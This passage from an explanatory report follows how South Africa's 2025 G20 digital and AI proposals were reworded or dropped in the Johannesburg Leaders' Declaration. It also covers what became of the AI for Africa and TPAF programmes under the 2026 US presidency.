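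His claim of agreement is partly fair, since the delegations in the room had accepted a common text the week before, but he overstates agreement on the frameworks themselves. In the DEWG's statement, the meeting only "noted" the connectivity framework, the method for measuring the value of digital public infrastructure and the guidelines for governing it. In diplomatic language, noting a document means acknowledging it without endorsing its contents.

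## What reached the leaders, and what became of it

The leaders adopted their declaration in Johannesburg on 22 November 2025. They gave AI its own section, under a heading that repeats the AI Task Force's full name. They covered the DEWG's main subjects, connectivity and DPI, in two paragraphs elsewhere, and left out many of the two bodies' other ideas. The declaration mentions the two new programmes, AI for Africa and the TPAF, but does not settle who would pay for them. Nine days later the United States took over the presidency and reorganised the G20's work on AI.

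### Where each body's work appears

The Leaders' Declaration (G20, 2025) first covers South Africa's four priorities: disasters, debt, energy finance and critical minerals. It then covers the subjects of the three task forces. AI takes up paragraphs 44 to 47 of 122, and the leaders welcomed the AI Task Force's work by name. Connectivity and DPI are in paragraphs 108 and 109, between scientific research and early childhood education in a long section on global development. The leaders did not mention the DEWG.

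The heading made AI more prominent than connectivity, but AI might have had its own heading even without a task force, as it did in New Delhi in 2023.

Small firms, another of the DEWG's priorities, appear in the section on inclusive growth. The leaders called them "engines of job creation, innovation, and local development", which is close to the DEWG's wording. Outside its own section, AI comes up only once, in the part of the declaration on the Finance Track. There the leaders supported using AI and crypto assets in finance while reducing the risks. They did not connect this to the task force, which South Africa had wanted to work across both tracks.

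### How the wording changed

Paragraphs 108 and 109 consist almost entirely of phrases from the DEWG's G20 statement. Paragraph 108 combines the statement's sentences on universal and meaningful connectivity, halving the digital gender gap by 2030 and an "open, fair, non-discriminatory" digital economy. The only notable addition is that digital infrastructure should be secure as well as affordable. Paragraph 109 merges two sentences on DPI and drops a phrase about respecting diversity. The 2030 target, carried over from earlier summits, is the only deadline in the leaders' passages on digital policy.

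The section on AI has two main sources. Paragraph 45 draws on one of them, earlier leaders' declarations. Its list of twelve issues that governments must address, from human rights to data governance, is almost word for word the one from New Delhi. In Johannesburg the leaders repeated the New Delhi promise of further discussions but left out its reference to "international governance for AI".

Paragraphs 46 and 47 come from the task force's G20 statement, with a few changes.

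| Subject | Task force, 30 September | Leaders, 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Africa | "Acknowledged" the initiative | "Welcome" its launch |
| Origin of AI for Africa | African Union, with the South African presidency | Not mentioned |
| Computing power in Africa | "We will promote access" | "We encourage the promotion of access" |
| Money and technical help | Encouragement of voluntary contributions | The same sentence |
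| TPAF | "Welcomed" its establishment | "Note" its establishment |
| Purpose of the TPAF | AI policies that respect human rights and serve the public interest | AI policies that draw on global experience and research |

The original text would have committed governments to promoting access to computing power, but the leaders' version only encourages others to do so, which lets governments leave the work to companies or donors. The leaders' version is weaker, but far more governments support it than the original, which only South Africa had formally backed.

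AI for Africa gained support between September and November, while the TPAF, which the leaders only noted, lost some. No published account explains either change. The TPAF's stated purpose also no longer mentioned human rights, although the leaders had listed them one paragraph earlier among the issues to address.

### What the leaders left out

Data governance was the most ambitious part of South Africa's plan, and the leaders cut it the most. It appears in their text only in the heading and as the last of the twelve issues. The leaders did not use the task force's annex on the subject, and they left out "data free flow with trust", which the DEWG's statement had supported.

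Other subjects disappeared too:

- deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content
- AI in public services
- international cooperation on AI research
- datasets in local and Indigenous languages, and fair payment for them
- the right of each jurisdiction to regulate AI
- tools for auditing AI systems
- AI's environmental impact

The leaders' declaration did not name any of the DEWG's tools, such as its framework for measuring the value of DPI, although it included comparable documents from other groups. For example, the leaders commended South Africa's voluntary toolkit on energy security, even though energy ministers had also failed to agree on a joint text. A tool could therefore reach the summit even if the ministers' meeting had produced only a chair's statement. The sherpas may have thought the DEWG's tools too technical, or perhaps nobody pushed hard enough for them.

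### How the sherpas reached a declaration

The best account of the final negotiations is by Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues (2026), in *South Africa’s G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World*. They work for the Institute for Economic Justice, an activist South African think tank that officially supported the country's sherpa team and sat in on some of the negotiations. This gave them unusual access, but also a reason to think well of the team's diplomacy.

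The sherpas needed an extra 23 hours of talks in their last round of meetings. According to Ramburuth and colleagues, South Africa had built trust by being open about the process and making sure every country had a stake in the result. It also had to deal with two governments that did not support the text.

The United States boycotted the summit and wanted it to end with only a chair's statement, as the meetings in Cape Town had. The sherpas opened the declaration with "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg", which limits it to the leaders who attended and avoids implying American agreement. Because the G20 has no charter, no written rule prevented South Africa from treating consensus as agreement among those present.

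Argentina did attend, so the same wording would not work. South Africa let it state its objections at the summit, and the others went ahead with the declaration. Foreign minister Pablo Quirno said that Argentina could not endorse it and criticised its treatment of the conflict in the Middle East. Neither country's public objections centred on the paragraphs about AI.

Ramburuth and colleagues call the adoption a "massive diplomatic success" and count AI and data governance among the issues South Africa managed to raise. They note that the declaration mentions Africa 52 times, compared with 14 in the previous year's Rio de Janeiro declaration. TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* (2025) also highlights the emphasis on Africa's role in new technologies.

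They are much more critical of the content. They counted the word "voluntary" 27 times, compared with eight in Rio and 30 in New Delhi. "Commit" and "commitment" appear 55 times, compared with 60 in Rio's shorter declaration. They conclude that the language softened slightly after Rio. They also quote Danny Bradlow, a professor who called the declaration "almost totally devoid of commitments for which states can be held accountable".

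The AI section fits the pattern, although word counts are a crude measure because a government can commit itself to something trivial. The word "commitments" appears there once, in a reference to earlier declarations. "Voluntary" appears twice, both times in wording the task force had already used.

On AI, Ramburuth and colleagues welcome the leaders' recognition that both developed and developing countries need a voice, and that the United Nations has a role. They think this matters because China, the United States and the European Union dominate AI governance. But they argue that the leaders weakened the point by placing the UN "alongside other relevant existing fora", and that the UN has no enforceable AI rules anyway. They call the overall result "institutionally cautious and operationally weak".

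They also criticise the leaders for dropping Rio's language on workers and on closing the digital divide. The complaint about workers is fair, although the task force's statement had already left out jobs. The complaint about the digital divide is only partly right, because the leaders did promise to bridge it in paragraph 108, separately from AI. The AI section itself does not mention that many people still lack the internet access needed to use AI.

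### The two programmes after the summit

AI for Africa is a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union, which developed it with the South African presidency. Governments, companies and other organisations can offer money or technical help with computing power, training, datasets and infrastructure. In a statement to the Cape Town conference on the initiative, the South Centre (2025) said AI for Africa would reinforce the African Union's AI strategy, its data policy framework and the digital trade protocol of the African free trade area.

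The TPAF belongs to UNESCO. WeeTracker's *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund* describes it as a web-based resource and assistance facility for countries writing policy on technology and AI. A ministry drafting its first AI law could use it to see what other countries had tried. It is open to countries outside the G20, which matters for Africa because South Africa is the continent's only national member.

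Neither the ministers nor the leaders named a budget or a first donor for either programme, or said who would run AI for Africa from day to day. After the summit, iAfrica reported that timelines and operating details were still to come. The Finance Track made firmer arrangements for its own African programme, the Africa Engagement Framework. South Africa offered to support it until 2030 with dedicated resources, coordination and annual updates, and the leaders welcomed the offer. AI for Africa had no equivalent plan for continuing after South Africa's presidency.

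Several governments and organisations announced money for AI in Africa around the same time or soon afterwards:

| Programme | Backers | Size and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact | United Kingdom, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), Community Jameel | £2.75 million to test which AI tools help people |
| AI safety hub at the University of Cape Town | United Kingdom, IDRC | Research on safety, security and peace |
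| AI for Development | United Arab Emirates | $1 billion |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | African Development Bank, UN Development Programme | Up to $10 billion by 2035 for adoption of AI |

Not all of this can be credited to the G20. The IDRC describes the Cape Town hub as the twelfth laboratory in an existing network, although the news site Techsoma presented the British money as support for AI for Africa. The Emirati pledge came at the Johannesburg summit, according to Werner (2025) in *UAE Announces $1 Billion ‘AI for Development’ Initiative at G20 Summit*, but it was not part of AI for Africa. The largest programme came out of a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, according to Channel Africa's *AfDB, UNDP launch $10 bln AI initiative to drive inclusive digital growth*. Its $10 billion is a fundraising target that the backers had not yet reached.

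UNESCO's work raises a similar question. Capital Ethiopia reported that Audrey Azoulay, then director-general, linked UNESCO's cooperation with the African Union and the South African presidency to training in Africa. UNESCO planned to train 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 judicial staff. In 2026 it also offered officials from Africa and small island states a six-month programme on AI ethics, which the ITU lists on its website. Participants learn to assess their country's readiness for AI and the possible effects of AI systems. The TPAF was supposed to provide this kind of help, but UNESCO has run such assessments for years and the listing does not mention the TPAF.

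By early December 2026, there was little public evidence of what either programme had done under its own name. There is still no published list of the countries the TPAF has advised or of contributions to AI for Africa. The programmes may have been more active than this suggests, since a small advisory service can work for months without publishing much.

### AI under the US presidency

According to the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump*, the United States promised to return the G20 to economic growth and cut its agenda to four working groups, on regulation, energy, technological innovation and trade. The DEWG was not among them. The United States does not appear to have formally abolished the DEWG, but it moved AI to the new group on innovation. The AI Task Force had no direct successor.

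South Africa could not defend its programmes from inside the G20 in 2026. The leaders in Johannesburg had insisted that all members take part "on an equal footing" in every G20 event, including summits. Within days, President Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited in 2026, citing its alleged mistreatment of white Afrikaners. The Lowy Institute points out that the exclusion also broke the usual link between one presidency and the next. The African Union was the only other African member that could have raised AI for Africa.

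The U.S. Department of Commerce and the White House science office hosted innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Unlike the digital ministers in Cape Town, they agreed on a consensus text, as the department's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) announced. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20 has 21 members, so his figure is consistent with South Africa's absence, although two of the remaining 20 are unions of countries.

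The United States adopted the ministers' statement without South Africa. The statement began "We, Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which is nearly the same wording South Africa had used in Johannesburg to adopt a text without the United States.

The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains the ministers' main agreement on regulation. Under it, governments should first apply their existing rules for each sector, such as medicine or transport, and write new ones only where there are gaps. They should also consider what people lose when a useful technology arrives late. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* summarised this as a call to avoid rules that hinder innovation. The principles are somewhat milder, since they allow new regulation and updates to old rules.

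Several subjects that the leaders had left out in Johannesburg returned in the ministers' G20 statement, while others were still missing.

| Subject | Cape Town, September 2025 | Johannesburg, November 2025 | Chapel Hill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in public services | Separate passage | No mention | One of six main themes |
| Data free flow with trust | Support from the DEWG | No mention | Support, for supply chains |
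| Fair payment | For local and Indigenous communities' material | No mention | For owners of intellectual property |
| Effects of AI on workers | No discussion by the task force | No mention | Training and career paths |
| Role of the UN in AI | Welcome for its resolutions | Recognition | No mention |
| Deepfakes | Concern | No mention | No mention |

The ministers acknowledged the G20 AI Principles of 2019 but did not mention AI for Africa, the TPAF or digital divides. They supported international cooperation and help for developing countries in general terms, and set out a separate programme on AI skills, the G20 AI Prosperity Objectives. They wanted each country to make its own AI governance policies and "preserve national sovereignty". The task force had also defended countries' right to regulate, but it had called for global AI governance in which developing countries could take part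 as well.

A White House official wanted to go further, and *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported just before the meeting that the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The ministers did not include such a request in their published texts. It would not necessarily affect the two South African programmes, because neither has the power to oversee anyone.

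The leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), which lists innovation through technology as one of the summit's three themes. They could adopt the Chapel Hill principles, add the American position on oversight bodies or leave AI to their ministers. The United Kingdom is due to hold the presidency in 2027 and South Korea in 2028, and either could reconvene the DEWG.
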